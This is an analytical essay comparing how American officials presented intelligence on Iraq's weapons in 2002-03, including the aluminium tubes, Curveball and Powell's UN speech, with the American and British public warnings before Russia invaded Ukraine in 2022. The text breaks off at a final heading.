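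| Nuclear programme | Restarted "in the view of most agencies"; INR disagrees at length | "Most analysts assess" that it has restarted |
| Drone | "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents"; Air Force disagrees | "most analysts assess" the same |
| Attacks on the United States | Iraq "for now appears to be drawing a line short of" terrorist attacks | Iraq could deliver biological weapons, "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

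The official responsible for the white paper told the committee that he had removed "we" for reasons of style. He did not know whether the paper would come out under the agencies' name or the whole government's, so readers might not have known who "we" were. He also thought the heading "Key Judgments" made it clear enough that everything under it was a judgement. This may well be why he removed the word, but the paper could easily have marked its judgements without it. A 1998 government white paper on Iraq's weapons hardly used "we" either, but it used "probably", "apparently" and "the evidence strongly suggests" instead.

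Officials gave another reason for not naming the dissenting agencies. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, they said, it would know that this was a plausible cover story. But the white paper said that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, so it had already revealed the supposed cover story. Iraq had also told UN inspectors about its rockets in 1996. The omission hid only that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts.

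In *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet*, Tenet explained that the agencies had left their judgements about Saddam's intentions out of the white paper partly to avoid revealing how they expected him to act. At the senator's request, he declassified some of them on 7 October, including the one about Saddam drawing a line short of terrorist attacks. This was just before the vote, so members of Congress could have taken that judgement into account. Both houses authorised the use of force by large majorities.

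The white paper gave the impression that the agencies knew Iraq was making nerve gas and had germ weapons that it might use in America. In the secret NIE, the agencies were highly confident that Iraq had the weapons, but they said they knew little about the stocks, identified which experts disagreed about the tubes and the drone, and judged that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States unless he thought he was about to lose power. The biggest difference between the two versions was therefore in how urgent the danger looked.

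### The aluminium tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a tube at very high speed, so the tube must be extremely strong. In 2001, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of a very hard aluminium alloy. Each was 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. UN resolutions prohibited Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose.

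In April 2001 the CIA told policymakers that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". Its analysts later argued that the tubes' dimensions matched those of a centrifuge that the engineer Gernot Zippe had designed in the 1950s, and that Iraq was demanding far greater precision than a rocket needs. They also pointed out that Iraq was paying a high price and buying through intermediaries in other countries, and that Saddam was following the purchase himself.

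The Energy Department published a different view a day after the CIA's first paper. A month later its analysts found that Iraq had been using tubes of the same diameter and thickness to make 81 mm rockets since the 1980s, and had declared more than 66,000 of them in 1996. Their eight-page technical analysis in August 2001 found that an aluminium rotor would perform about half as well as one made from the materials Iraq had used before 1991. It also found that the tubes' walls were more than three times too thick and that the coating Iraq wanted was wrong for a centrifuge. To use the tubes in centrifuges, Iraqi engineers would have had to abandon a design they had already tested and start again with a worse one. The department called the centrifuge theory "credible but unlikely".

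Senate Select Committee on Intelligence staff checked the CIA's arguments that the aluminum tubes were for centrifuges and found little support for them. The tubes' inside diameter was close to that of one of Zippe's centrifuge designs, but the tubes were more than twice as long and their walls were more than three times as thick. The information about Saddam's interest in the tubes came from a single report, which gave no reason for it. Iraq's use of intermediaries did not show that the tubes were for centrifuges, because Iraq also used them to buy legal goods.

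The argument about precision was stronger, because Iraq had asked for unusually precise tubes. An Army intelligence centre supported the CIA on this point, but its analyst had not read the Energy Department's papers and did not know the specifications of the Medusa, an Italian rocket that Iraq was copying. The Medusa's body had the same alloy and dimensions as the tubes. American rocket engineers told the committee that the tubes were more precise than rockets required but "perfectly usable" for them, and that inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision. UN inspectors in Iraq reached the same conclusion in early 2003. They found documents showing that a ministry had ordered its engineers to improve the rocket without redesigning it, and that tighter specifications were one of the few changes the engineers could make.

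The CIA's view still prevailed inside the government, partly because analysts at other agencies rarely saw its arguments and so could not answer them. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA wrote at least nine more papers about the tubes, most of which went only to senior policymakers. Tenet said he did not hear of the dispute until mid-September 2002. That month the CIA asked outside contractors for a second opinion and gave them only its own material. They agreed with the CIA a day later.

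The public heard about the tubes on 8 September 2002, when the *New York Times* reported on them, citing official sources. The same day Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said on CNN that they were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Five days later the paper reported that experts disagreed, but an official told the paper that the best scientists at laboratories such as Oak Ridge supported the CIA. According to Energy Department officials, the great majority of those scientists did not support the CIA's view.

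The white paper reported that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Of the four agencies that analysed all the available intelligence, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought so, while the Energy Department and INR did not. The majority depended on counting two other agencies, whose main work was intercepting communications and taking satellite pictures.

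### Powell prepares his speech

Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the fullest version of the American case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He wanted to persuade allies and the American public that Iraq was hiding weapons from the inspectors, who had returned in November. He told the Council that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources".

Powell tried to base his speech on solid intelligence. The White House had asked the CIA for material in December and chose him as the speaker in late January. He spent several days at CIA headquarters reviewing the draft with Tenet and the analysts, and told them to use only corroborated intelligence. The speech does not mention African uranium, although eight days earlier, in his State of the Union address, Bush had cited the British claim that Iraq had sought it.

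INR rated the claims in the draft, giving five stars to a "smoking gun" and marking those it did not believe "WEAK". In its memo of 31 January it objected to 38 items, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the drafters removed or changed 28 of them. Powell did not play an intercept about the tubes that INR thought was out of context and "highly misleading". The drafters also cut a line about terrorists picking up biological weapons in Baghdad. On 3 February INR called the new draft "vastly improved" but listed several remaining problems.

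The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) compares the memos with the speech and finds that many claims stayed in despite INR's warnings. Powell told the Council that Saddam's son Qusay had ordered officials to clear banned weapons out of the palaces, and that agents were driving secret files around the countryside in cars. He also said that intelligence officers were posing as weapons scientists, although INR had objected that inspectors were often leading scientists themselves and were unlikely to be fooled. INR had also complained that the draft presented informants' stories as fact, with phrases such as "we know that", which Powell used repeatedly in the speech.

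### The speech, claim by claim

Powell played intercepted recordings of Iraqi officers talking about the inspections. In one, an officer worried that inspectors might see a "modified vehicle". INR thought the conversation was strong evidence that Iraq was hiding banned equipment, but that the equipment was more likely for anti-aircraft missiles than for the long-range missiles the edited text suggested.

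Another recording was much weaker evidence. An officer told a subordinate to look for "forbidden ammo" before the inspectors came. In the State Department's translation, he then said headquarters had sent a message "to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas". Powell's version was an order to "clean out all of the areas", followed by "Make sure there is nothing there", but neither phrase is in the translation. Investigators later learned that, a few days before the conversation, Iraqi commanders had been told they would be held responsible if inspectors found any banned weapons in their units, so the officer may simply have been obeying the UN.

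The Intercept calls this fabrication and says that Powell consciously deceived the world. The change of wording is well documented, and it turned an ambiguous conversation into an incriminating one. Powell's intent is less clear. The journalist Bob Woodward wrote in *Plan of Attack* that Powell had decided to add his own interpretation. If Powell was already sure that Iraq was hiding weapons, he may have believed that he was clarifying the officer's meaning, but his listeners could not tell which words were his.

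The most vivid part of Powell's speech described mobile laboratories, lorries and railway wagons fitted out to make biological weapons. He cited four human sources. The main one, codenamed "Curveball", was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had defected to Germany and claimed to have been present when an accident killed 12 technicians in 1998. Only one American intelligence official had met him. German intelligence had questioned him and passed its reports to the American agencies, which later gave 95 of them to the Senate committee.

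That official, a Defense Department specialist working at the CIA, read the draft a day or two before the speech and was alarmed. Curveball had turned up to their meeting in 2000 with a terrible hangover, and his handlers were having trouble confirming his identity. The specialist also doubted the second source. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already warned, in a May 2002 notice, that the fourth source, an Iraqi major, had made things up, but the defence official who attended the drafting meetings did not realise that the speech referred to the same man.

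The specialist put his concerns in an email on 4 February, but nobody told Powell about them. The deputy head of the CIA's Iraq task force invited the specialist to talk it over, but reminded him that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". He added that "the Powers That Be" probably did not care much whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. The deputy later told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that he had been trying to calm a friend down, and that the CIA's analysts had heard the same objections many times.

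INR did not catch the problem either. Its first memo did not mark the claims about mobile laboratories as weak, and its only comment on the 1998 accident was a note supplying the year, which the draft had left blank. INR's analysts could spot an implausible story, but they could not know when a plausible one came from unreliable sources.

Powell showed a satellite photograph of bunkers with a truck beside them. He called the truck a "signature item" of chemical weapons, saying it was there to decontaminate people after an accident. INR had warned that such vehicles were water trucks and had ordinary uses, including fighting fires. Powell also said that Iraq had scraped away soil at the al-Musayyib depot to hide traces of chemical weapons. The imagery analysts had mentioned that possibility but had also called such scraping a common fire precaution at ammunition depots.

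Another picture showed trucks lined up at a vaccine institute two days before the inspections resumed. Powell said this was almost never seen there. An analyst at the government's satellite imagery agency had reviewed older pictures and thought such traffic was routine, but his colleague disagreed, and the dispute was never reported outside the agency.

In the published text, *Secretary of State Speech on Iraq's Failure to Disarm* (2003), Powell admits that experts disagreed about the aluminum tubes, which Rice had not done. But he also said that Iraq had ordered them to a precision that "far exceeds U.S. requirements for comparable rockets". INR had told him two days earlier that this was wrong, because the American Mark 66 rocket used the same alloy and had similar tolerances. INR conceded that he could fairly call the precision suspicious.

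Powell added a new claim about magnets. Iraq wanted to make some weighing 20 to 30 grams, and he said the magnets in its old centrifuges had weighed the same. Energy Department engineers later explained that the old magnets of that weight were made of a different, stronger material, and that the old centrifuge design would not have worked with the new tubes.

In his speech, Powell described a "sinister nexus" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. He said Iraq was harbouring a network led by Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, and that a captured al-Qaeda member had described Iraqi training in chemical and biological weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in 2004 that this part of the speech was consistent with the CIA's papers and that analysts had checked it carefully.

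Those papers were uneven. In June 2002 the CIA's counterterrorism analysts wrote one that was, by their own description, "purposefully aggressive" in looking for connections between Iraq and al-Qaeda. A senior CIA manager had asked them how far they could stretch the evidence. The CIA's Middle East analysts thought the contacts had been only occasional and wary, and somebody complained to the agency's ombudsman that the paper did not make this disagreement clear. Meanwhile, a small team at the Pentagon was telling officials that the CIA was underestimating the relationship.

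The captured man, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, withdrew his story in January 2004 and said he had invented it to stop mistreatment by his interrogators. The Defense Intelligence Agency had suspected as early as February 2002 that he was misleading his interrogators. Powell did not mention the agency's doubts or the conditions under which al-Libi had talked.

### How people reacted

Powell's speech could be effective even if parts of it were wrong. *Powell's U.N. Speech* (Phillips, 2003), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, conceded that Powell had no smoking gun but said he had proved "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that Iraq was not cooperating. *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat* (Cirincione, 2003) agreed that Powell had proved deception, but said most governments had heard nothing to show that the danger was urgent enough to justify an invasion.

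Powell's speech modestly raised American support for an invasion. Gallup found that support for sending ground troops to remove Saddam rose from 58% in the days before the speech to 63% in the days after it, then fell to 59% by the third week of February. A clear majority had already favoured an invasion, so the speech cannot explain most of the support for it. Powell also failed to win over the Security Council. The United States, Britain and Spain sought a further resolution but gave up in March for lack of votes.

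### What the investigators found

The Iraq Survey Group's main report, published in the autumn of 2004, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and had given up biological weapons by the mid-1990s. Searchers found only small numbers of old chemical shells. Saddam had hoped to rebuild some of these programmes once the UN lifted its sanctions, but had no formal plan for doing so. The group thought the aluminium tubes were most likely for rockets. Two trailers the CIA had at first identified as mobile biological laboratories were almost certainly for making hydrogen, which the Iraqi army used in weather balloons. Curveball admitted to the *Guardian* in 2011 that he had made up his story.

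The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence unanimously approved its first report in July 2004. The committee found that most of the NIE's main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the intelligence, though those on missiles were reasonable. It blamed "group think", in which analysts assumed that Iraq had weapons, dismissed informants who denied it as lying or ignorant, and treated the lack of evidence as proof that Iraq was hiding the weapons well. The committee also criticised the white paper for misrepresenting the agencies' judgements, and concluded that much of what the CIA had provided or cleared for Powell was "overstated, misleading, or incorrect".

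Senators had agreed to examine the politicians' use of the intelligence later. Their report on that subject did not come out until June 2008, and the committee approved it by ten votes to five. The majority compared speeches by Bush, Powell and Vice President Dick Cheney with the intelligence available at the time. It found that most statements about Iraq's weapons had some support, although the speakers had often left out doubts and disagreements. But the agencies' reporting did not support suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, and it contradicted claims that Saddam was ready to give terrorists weapons for use against the United States. The Republicans who voted against the report complained that it ignored similar statements by Democrats.

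### Releasing the NIE to defend the war

By the summer of 2003 searchers had found no weapons, and the White House was being criticized over the uranium claim. On 6 July Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador whom the CIA had sent to Niger in 2002 to investigate the claim, accused the government of twisting the intelligence. Two days later Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, met the reporter Judith Miller and told her about the NIE's claims on Iraq's weapons, including that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium.

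Libby later testified that Bush had approved this through Cheney. Other senior officials did not know about the approval and were still discussing whether to declassify the same document. The disclosure was a plant, since Libby did not speak on the record and almost everyone else thought the NIE was still secret. When prosecutors revealed his testimony, the National Security Archive (2006), a research group that campaigns for the release of government records, quoted its director joking that governments leak from the top.

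On 18 July the White House publicly released the NIE's summary and a few other passages. It wanted to show that Bush had relied on what the agencies told him, and the text largely supported this. But the release also included INR's opinion that the uranium claim was "highly dubious", along with most of the caveats and dissents missing from the white paper. Critics could now compare the two documents for the first time.

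The National Security Archive (2004) later asked for the whole NIE. The CIA sent 93 pages, but only 14 contained any text, and almost all of that text was already public. Officials were evidently more willing to declassify passages for the White House than for historians.

By then the CIA no longer supported the uranium claim. In a memo on 17 June, its analysts had told Tenet that, without the forged documents from Niger, there was not enough evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. They did not send the memo outside the agency, so the White House may not have known that the analysts had abandoned the judgement it cited in its own defence three weeks later.

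### Analytic error and political overstatement

Defenders of the Bush administration usually explain the false claims by saying that the intelligence agencies were wrong and officials repeated what they were told. Critics usually say that officials wanted a war and exaggerated the evidence.

Most of the false claims about the weapons were mistakes. The agencies told the president in secret, with high confidence, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Powell tried harder than anyone else to remove weak material from his speech, but it was still mostly wrong, largely because the CIA stood behind its central claims. Even if the white paper had kept every caveat, the public would still have read that the agencies believed, wrongly, that Iraq had these weapons.

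But error cannot explain why officials were so certain before the NIE existed. Cheney declared in August 2002 that there was "no doubt" Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. The Associated Press' *Powell's case for war* reports that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told senators in July 2003 that the government had acted without "dramatic new evidence" and had seen the old evidence differently after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Error also cannot explain Rice's statement about the tubes or the claims of a partnership with al-Qaeda, because the agencies had recorded serious doubts about both. These were the claims that made Iraq look like an urgent danger to Americans. Many governments thought Saddam had some banned weapons, but far fewer thought this was a reason to invade.

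The white paper does not fit either explanation well. Intelligence officers, not politicians, removed the caveats, and the Carnegie Endowment (2004) therefore lists "misrepresentation of intelligence by the intelligence community itself" as a separate cause. But the officers were writing for the public at policymakers' request.

Whether policymakers also influenced the secret judgements is still disputed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence interviewed more than 200 people and found no analyst who said that pressure had changed a conclusion about Iraq's weapons. But an internal review for the CIA said that constant questions about al-Qaeda had created "significant pressure" to find a connection. The committee's Republican chairman dismissed this as a single unsupported sentence. Asking only whether pressure changed analysts' conclusions may be too narrow a test. Most analysts already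 believed that Iraq had weapons, and the email about Curveball suggests that at least one official saw little point in raising doubts because he thought the war was coming anyway.

When the inspectors returned, both groups had a chance to reconsider. The inspectors visited the vaccine institute and found no sign of biological weapons work. They also checked Iraq's explanation for the tubes and found it consistent with the evidence. The CIA responded with reports suggesting that Iraq was deceiving the inspectors, and the invasion began on 20 March 2003.

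## The American and British warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In 2014 Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine and began backing separatists in the eastern Donbas region. It massed troops near the Ukrainian border in the spring of 2021 and again that autumn. This time the American intelligence agencies concluded that President Vladimir Putin was preparing to invade. American officials privately warned allied governments and Putin in October and November, and over the winter the American and British governments told the public what they thought he was planning. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

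Officials who ran the campaign have since described it in many interviews. They are the main source for what happened inside the two governments, and most are proud of the campaign.

### Private warnings, October and November 2021

John Sullivan, then the American ambassador in Moscow, recalled in the Harvard Gazette's *Imagining a different Russia* (2024) that American and Russian officials had rarely discussed Ukraine during Joe Biden's first six months as president. In mid-October senior officials told Biden and his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (no relation), that Russia was preparing to attack. The Washington Post later interviewed more than three dozen American, Ukrainian, European and NATO officials about this period, according to LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022). According to The Brussels Times' summary of the Post's findings, *US warned of Russian invasion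 for months but EU dithered*, Biden's advisers relied on satellite images, intercepted messages and local sources. They expected an attack in the winter but could not give a date.

At a Group of 20 summit at the end of October, American officials briefed Britain, France and Germany on the top-secret evidence, according to the Washington Post's *The secret planning that kept the White House a step ahead*. Biden also decided to confront Putin directly, and sent William Burns, the CIA director and a former ambassador to Russia, to do so. Calabresi (2024) gives the fullest account of the trip in *Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets*, a TIME article based on interviews with more than a dozen officials. Eric Green, who then handled Russia at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, told him the aim was to show the Russians they could not count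 on surprise. But the White House did not want Burns to give away sources and methods, so officials prepared a downgraded version of the October briefing for him.

Burns reached Moscow in early November. Putin was in the resort town of Sochi, so they spoke by telephone from the office of Putin's foreign policy adviser. Burns left feeling that he had achieved nothing.

On the way home his team gave European Union and NATO partners a more detailed version of the intelligence. The French, the Germans and others replied that the Americans always overreacted and that Russia had too much to lose, a senior American intelligence official told Calabresi. When Biden heard about these doubts, he told Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, to "get out there" and start sharing. She went to NATO headquarters in Brussels to warn the allies, but mainly the British and the Baltic states took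 the threat seriously.

How much the allies saw is not entirely clear. Britain and the United States shared some raw reporting in private, according to Dylan and Maguire. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, writes that Washington withheld raw intercepts and reports from many European governments, which made them more suspicious. Both accounts may be true, because access depended on how much the Americans trusted each country. Governments that received only conclusions had to take them on trust, and the public soon had to do the same.

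### How officials cleared a release

Jake Sullivan and his deputy, Jon Finer, ran the public campaign from the White House, working with Burns and Haines. Green told Calabresi that going public first would give the White House more influence over the story, that people had a right to know about something so serious, and that the government would look terrible if they later learned it had known and kept quiet.

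Before the invasion, requests to release intelligence were simply emails on the government's classified network, mostly from Biden, Sullivan and others in the White House. They went to Haines's office, where fewer than ten officials handled this work. These officials agreed on wording with the agency that had supplied the intelligence, and sometimes Burns or another agency head had to approve it. The officers who had classified the material were often reluctant to release it. Sullivan says the intelligence professionals made the final decision.

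Officials called this a "strategic downgrade". The agencies cleared a single fact, map or graphic for a particular purpose, and White House staff learned not to ask for whole finished reports. Sullivan told Calabresi that "strategic" meant not publishing every tactical detail that came in. Each request had to serve an agreed aim and rest on a high-confidence assessment, a rule officials linked to the mistakes over Iraq. The NSC's spokesman, John Kirby, said the aims for Ukraine were to help Kyiv on the battlefield, strengthen NATO and keep the United States out of the war.

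These rules developed as requests increased. One aim concerns the battlefield, which suggests that at least some of the rules date from after the invasion, so it is hard to know how strictly anyone applied the high-confidence test in January 2022. Haines's office later introduced a standard form that records who wants the material, who will use it and by when, where it came from, why it should be released and exactly what the user may say. Her office had once received one or two requests a month, but by 2024 it sometimes received many more than that in a day.

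Officials have described the British process in much less detail. The Foreign Office issued one of the main British warnings and the Ministry of Defence issued others. On the day of the invasion, Richard Moore, the head of MI6, wrote that Russia could no longer use disinformation to disguise a "long planned" attack. He also pointed to the disclosures his service had supported.

### What the releases claimed

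The American and British governments made public claims about where Russian troops were, what Russia planned to do with them, how it meant to deceive people and what Putin had decided. Outsiders could check the claims about where the troops were, but almost none of the others.

| Date | Release | What it asserted | Could outsiders check it at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | American document given to the Washington Post | Troop positions and a plan | Positions, yes; the plan, no |
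| 14 January 2022 | American warning of a staged attack in eastern Ukraine | A deception | No |
| 22 January | British statement on a pro-Russian leader for Kyiv | A plan | No, except for the background of the people named |
| 3 February | American claim about a fake atrocity video | A deception | No |
| 17 February | British Defence Intelligence post | Troop positions and a possible plan | Positions, yes; the plan, no |
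| 17 February | Antony Blinken's speech to the UN Security Council | Troop positions, a plan and a deception | Positions, yes; the rest only by waiting |
| 18 February | Biden's answer to a reporter | A decision | No |

Analysts outside government followed Russia's military build-up through commercial satellite images, phone videos and soldiers' dating profiles. Harrington (2022), in *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, points out that these sources gave the public a good view of what Russia could do but very little idea of what it intended. In November 2021, a European diplomat who had seen the evidence of a build-up still saw no sign that Putin intended to attack.

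Military equipment can be evidence of intentions. Dylan and Maguire ask why Russia would have moved field hospitals, bridging units and spare ammunition to the border if it was bluffing. But this is an inference, and in January and February many well-informed people reached a different conclusion.

### The December document

The White House began with the claim that was easiest to support. Officials found commercial satellite photographs of the same build-up that American spy satellites had recorded, so they could publish pictures without revealing how good the government's own pictures were. They added details from the October briefing and information from news reports, had the agencies clear the material, and gave it to Shane Harris, an intelligence reporter at the Washington Post. The paper published the story on 3 December.

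The document included a map of Russian forces in four areas. According to the Washington Examiner's *US intelligence warns of Russia planning massive military offensive against Ukraine* (2021), it estimated that about 70,000 troops were near the border and that the number could rise to 175,000. The larger force would form 100 battalion tactical groups, which are self-contained units with their own armour and artillery. An unnamed official said Russia planned an offensive that could begin in early 2022.

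In WRVO's *Russia is planning military action toward Ukraine as soon as next year* (2021), a radio host said that Harris had "obtained" the documents, which made the story sound like a leak. Calabresi reported only in 2024 that the NSC had given Harris the package. The release was an unusual mixture of a declassification and a plant, because the document was unclassified and other news organisations soon had its contents, but the officials who explained it would not give their names.

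In *US intelligence sees Russian plan for possible Ukraine invasion* (2021), a New York Times report, officials kept the most important caveat, stressing that the intelligence did not show that Putin had decided to carry out the plan. The American white paper on Iraq had dropped or softened similar caveats.

Independent analysts could confirm that the build-up was real. Konrad Muzyka, who studies the Russian and Belarusian armed forces, compared satellite images from September and December for BuzzFeed News and attributed much of the growth at one site to a newly created regiment. The total number of troops was less certain: The National Interest's *Is Russia Getting Ready to Invade Ukraine?* noted that Ukrainian military intelligence counted 94,000 at the border, about a third more than the Americans did.

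Nobody outside government could see the war plan, but people could watch for the forecast that the force would more than double. CBS News' *U.S. warns of possible Russian invasion of Ukraine with 175,000 troops* reported that the troops in place in December lacked the support units they needed to invade, and that Russia was rapidly recruiting reservists to provide them. By mid-February, American officials estimated the force at more than 150,000. The buildup made the December document much more credible than when it came out, though it did not prove that Russia intended to attack.

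### A staged pretext and a puppet government

In January the two governments began making claims about secret Russian plans, without releasing pictures to support them. On 14 January American officials said that Russia had already sent a group of operatives to carry out a false-flag operation in eastern Ukraine, an attack that Russia would stage and blame on Ukraine. The claim concerned something that had already happened, but outsiders had no way to find the operatives.

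Late on 22 January the British foreign secretary, Liz Truss, published a claim that Russia was looking to install a friendly leader in Kyiv after an invasion. According to the British foreign ministry's press release, *Kremlin plan to install pro-Russian leadership in Ukraine exposed* (FCDO, 2022), Russia was considering Yevhen Murayev, a former member of the Ukrainian parliament. The ministry also named four former Ukrainian politicians, including the former prime minister Mykola Azarov. It said that Russian intelligence had links with them and that some of them were in contact with officers planning an attack.

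The wording was more careful than the headline. The ministry called Murayev only "a potential candidate" and said Russia was still considering whether to invade. It did not accuse the other four of agreeing to join a government, although a hurried reader could easily think it did. It also did not use the phrases of the probability yardstick or give a level of confidence. It said only that it had "information that indicates" the plan, which could describe anything from a recording of a Kremlin meeting to one informant's guess.

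The ministry declined to provide evidence, DW reported the next day. People could still look into Murayev, and Euromaidan Press' *UK warns of Russian plan for coup in Ukraine* pointed out that he was under Russian sanctions. That made him an odd choice for Moscow, though it did not rule him out.

Three days later the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told Parliament that Britain was declassifying "compelling intelligence" about Russian plans. Dylan and Maguire rightly think this stretched the term, because Britain had published conclusions and Parliament was no more able than before to judge the intelligence behind them.

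### The fake video

On 3 February Ned Price, the US State Department's spokesman, told reporters that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, using corpses, staged explosions and actors playing mourners, and use the film as an excuse to invade. He described the video as one of several options and said he did not know whether Russia would use it.

Matt Lee, the Associated Press's State Department correspondent, asked for evidence. He said that talk of "crisis actors" was getting into the territory of Alex Jones, an American broadcaster known for conspiracy theories. Price answered that the claim came from declassified intelligence. When Lee asked where it was, Price replied, "I just delivered it," and offered to have his opening statement printed out (State Department, 2022).

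Lee said that a series of allegations was not evidence. He brought up Iraq's weapons and official assurances that Kabul would not fall to the Taliban. The city had fallen six months earlier. Price said that the government had to protect its sources and published such information only when it was confident. He eventually suggested that people who doubted the American and British governments might prefer to "find solace" in what Russia was putting out.

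Price's reply probably described what the agencies had cleared, although it sounded absurd. Under the downgrade system they usually approved wording rather than a document, so he may have had nothing else to give Lee, who took declassified intelligence to mean something he could read.

Price said the aim of publishing the claim was to deter Russia from making the video and, if that failed, to make sure that nobody believed it. Deterrence did not require evidence, because anyone in Moscow planning such a video would already know the claim was true. But without evidence, other people had to trust the American government, and some, like Lee, did not.

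Price had said that if the video never appeared, this would not show that Russia had never planned it. "But then it's unprovable," Lee said. Harrington raises the same difficulty and asks who should bear the burden of proof. If no video appeared, a government that would not discuss its sources could not show that its warning had worked.

*The U.S. Warning of a Fake Russian Video Isn’t Alex Jones Territory*, a commentary from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group that studies foreign interference, defends Price's claim as plausible because Russia had used fabricated evidence before. But it faults Price for explaining the claim badly and for being hostile to the press. A record of similar deceptions is a reason to take such a warning seriously, but it cannot show that Russia was planning this particular video.

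The exchange spread widely online. According to Calabresi, the NSC concluded from it that declassification would work only if the government was credible enough to overcome its history of bad intelligence and propaganda.

### Dates that passed

By mid-February the two governments were publishing something about Russia almost every day, and some of their forecasts had begun to look wrong. In December officials had said an invasion could come as soon as January, but January ended without one. On 11 February Jake Sullivan warned that Russia might attack within days, possibly before the Beijing Winter Olympics ended on the 20th. Other officials had suggested Putin would wait until after the Games to avoid embarrassing China.

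Newspapers reported that American officials had given allies 16 February 2022 as a possible date for the invasion. The Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, declared it a day of national unity, and Russia did not invade that day. It had still not invaded when the Beijing Winter Olympics closed on 20 February.

Most of these were the earliest dates on which officials thought Russia could attack, so "as soon as January" was not a prediction of an attack in January. This distinction tended to be lost in headlines and on casual listeners. On 17 February, anyone who judged the warnings by the dates alone would have had good reason to doubt them.

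### Britain's Defence Intelligence posts

On 15 February Russia announced that some of its troops were returning to their bases. The next day the head of British Defence Intelligence, Jim Hockenhull, who rarely spoke in public, said he had seen no evidence of a withdrawal. He said armoured vehicles, helicopters and a field hospital were moving towards the border.

On 17 February the Ministry of Defence posted an intelligence update on Twitter. The update warned that Russia could invade Ukraine without further notice and included a map of the routes its forces might take. After the invasion the ministry posted such updates daily, each with a few short paragraphs on the fighting or the state of the Russian army.

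The ministry did not explain how it knew what it reported. In February, however, people could compare its statements about troops with commercial satellite images, which did not support the Russian account. Russia made a mistake in that respect by announcing the withdrawal, because it contradicted the Western governments on the subject that outsiders could check best.

### Blinken at the Security Council

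Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, addressed the UN Security Council on the same day. Colin Powell had presented the American case against Iraq there 19 years earlier, and Blinken raised the comparison himself. He acknowledged that some people were recalling earlier intelligence that had turned out to be wrong, and said, "I am here today not to start a war, but to prevent one" (Rev, *Sec of State Antony Blinken Addresses Russia-Ukraine Crisis UN Speech Transcript*, 2022).

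He then predicted that Russia would manufacture a pretext, and that its leaders might "theatrically convene emergency meetings" to discuss it. Missiles and bombs would fall across Ukraine while Russia jammed communications and carried out cyberattacks. Tanks and soldiers would then advance on targets that Russia had already mapped, probably including Kyiv. Russia would also single out certain groups of Ukrainians.

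Powell had given his audience far more to examine than Blinken did, playing recordings and showing photographs, but he was wrong about most of it. Blinken did neither, and admitted that he did not know precisely how things would play out. PBS's *Sec. Blinken gives remarks at the U.N* noted that he did not elaborate on his evidence that Russia had mapped targets. He argued that months of visible troop movements bore out his information.

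Blinken's claims were also much easier to check than Powell's. Powell's claims concerned hidden weapons, and it took an invasion and more than a year of searching to settle them. Blinken predicted public events that would happen within days if he was right. If Russia did not invade, he said, the United States would be relieved and would "gladly accept any criticism". He asked Russia to announce that it would not attack and then to send its troops home.

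Part of his forecast was easy to get right. His list of possible pretexts included a bombing, a mass grave, a drone strike and a real or fake chemical attack, and he added that Russia might simply make an outrageous accusation. Almost any incident in the Donbas would have fitted. His forecast of a large attack aimed at Kyiv was much riskier, because many people who expected an invasion thought it would be confined to the east.

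Russia's representative called Blinken's claims "groundless accusations", as Blinken reminded the Council a year later in remarks published by the State Department (2023). When he made the claims, Blinken also proposed meeting Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, the following week.

### Biden says that Putin has decided

Until 18 February, American officials had been careful to say that they did not know whether Putin had made up his mind. That day, Biden said in prepared remarks, published by the American Presidency Project, that Russian forces intended to attack in the coming days and would target Kyiv. A reporter asked whether he had any indication that Putin had decided. "As of this moment, I'm convinced he's made the decision," Biden replied.

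Axios' *Biden says he's "convinced" Putin has decided to invade Ukraine* noted that the government had been unsure about this only days before. Biden did not explain the change. When a reporter asked what reason he had to believe that Putin was considering "that option at all", apparently meaning diplomacy, he said only that the United States had "a significant intelligence capability". Shortly before, when asked about Russian nuclear exercises, he had said that it was hard to read Putin's mind.

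The claim that Putin had decided to invade was the hardest of all to check. Satellite images cannot show a decision, and a leader can reverse one without anyone outside his circle knowing he had made it. Biden said that diplomacy remained possible until Putin acted. If Russia had not attacked, Biden could have said that Putin had changed his mind. Lee had found much the same difficulty in the claim about the video.

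That day there was an explosion in Donetsk, one of the two main separatist cities, and separatist leaders ordered a mass evacuation, claiming that Ukraine was about to attack. Calabresi treats the explosion as the false-flag operation the White House had predicted. It fits the general warning, but it was not the film Price had described. On 21 February Putin held a televised meeting of his security council and recognised the two separatist regions as independent states. Blinken cancelled a meeting he and Lavrov had agreed to hold on 24 February. Russian forces attacked on the morning of the 24th, and some headed for Kyiv.

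## What the Ukraine warnings achieved and what they did not

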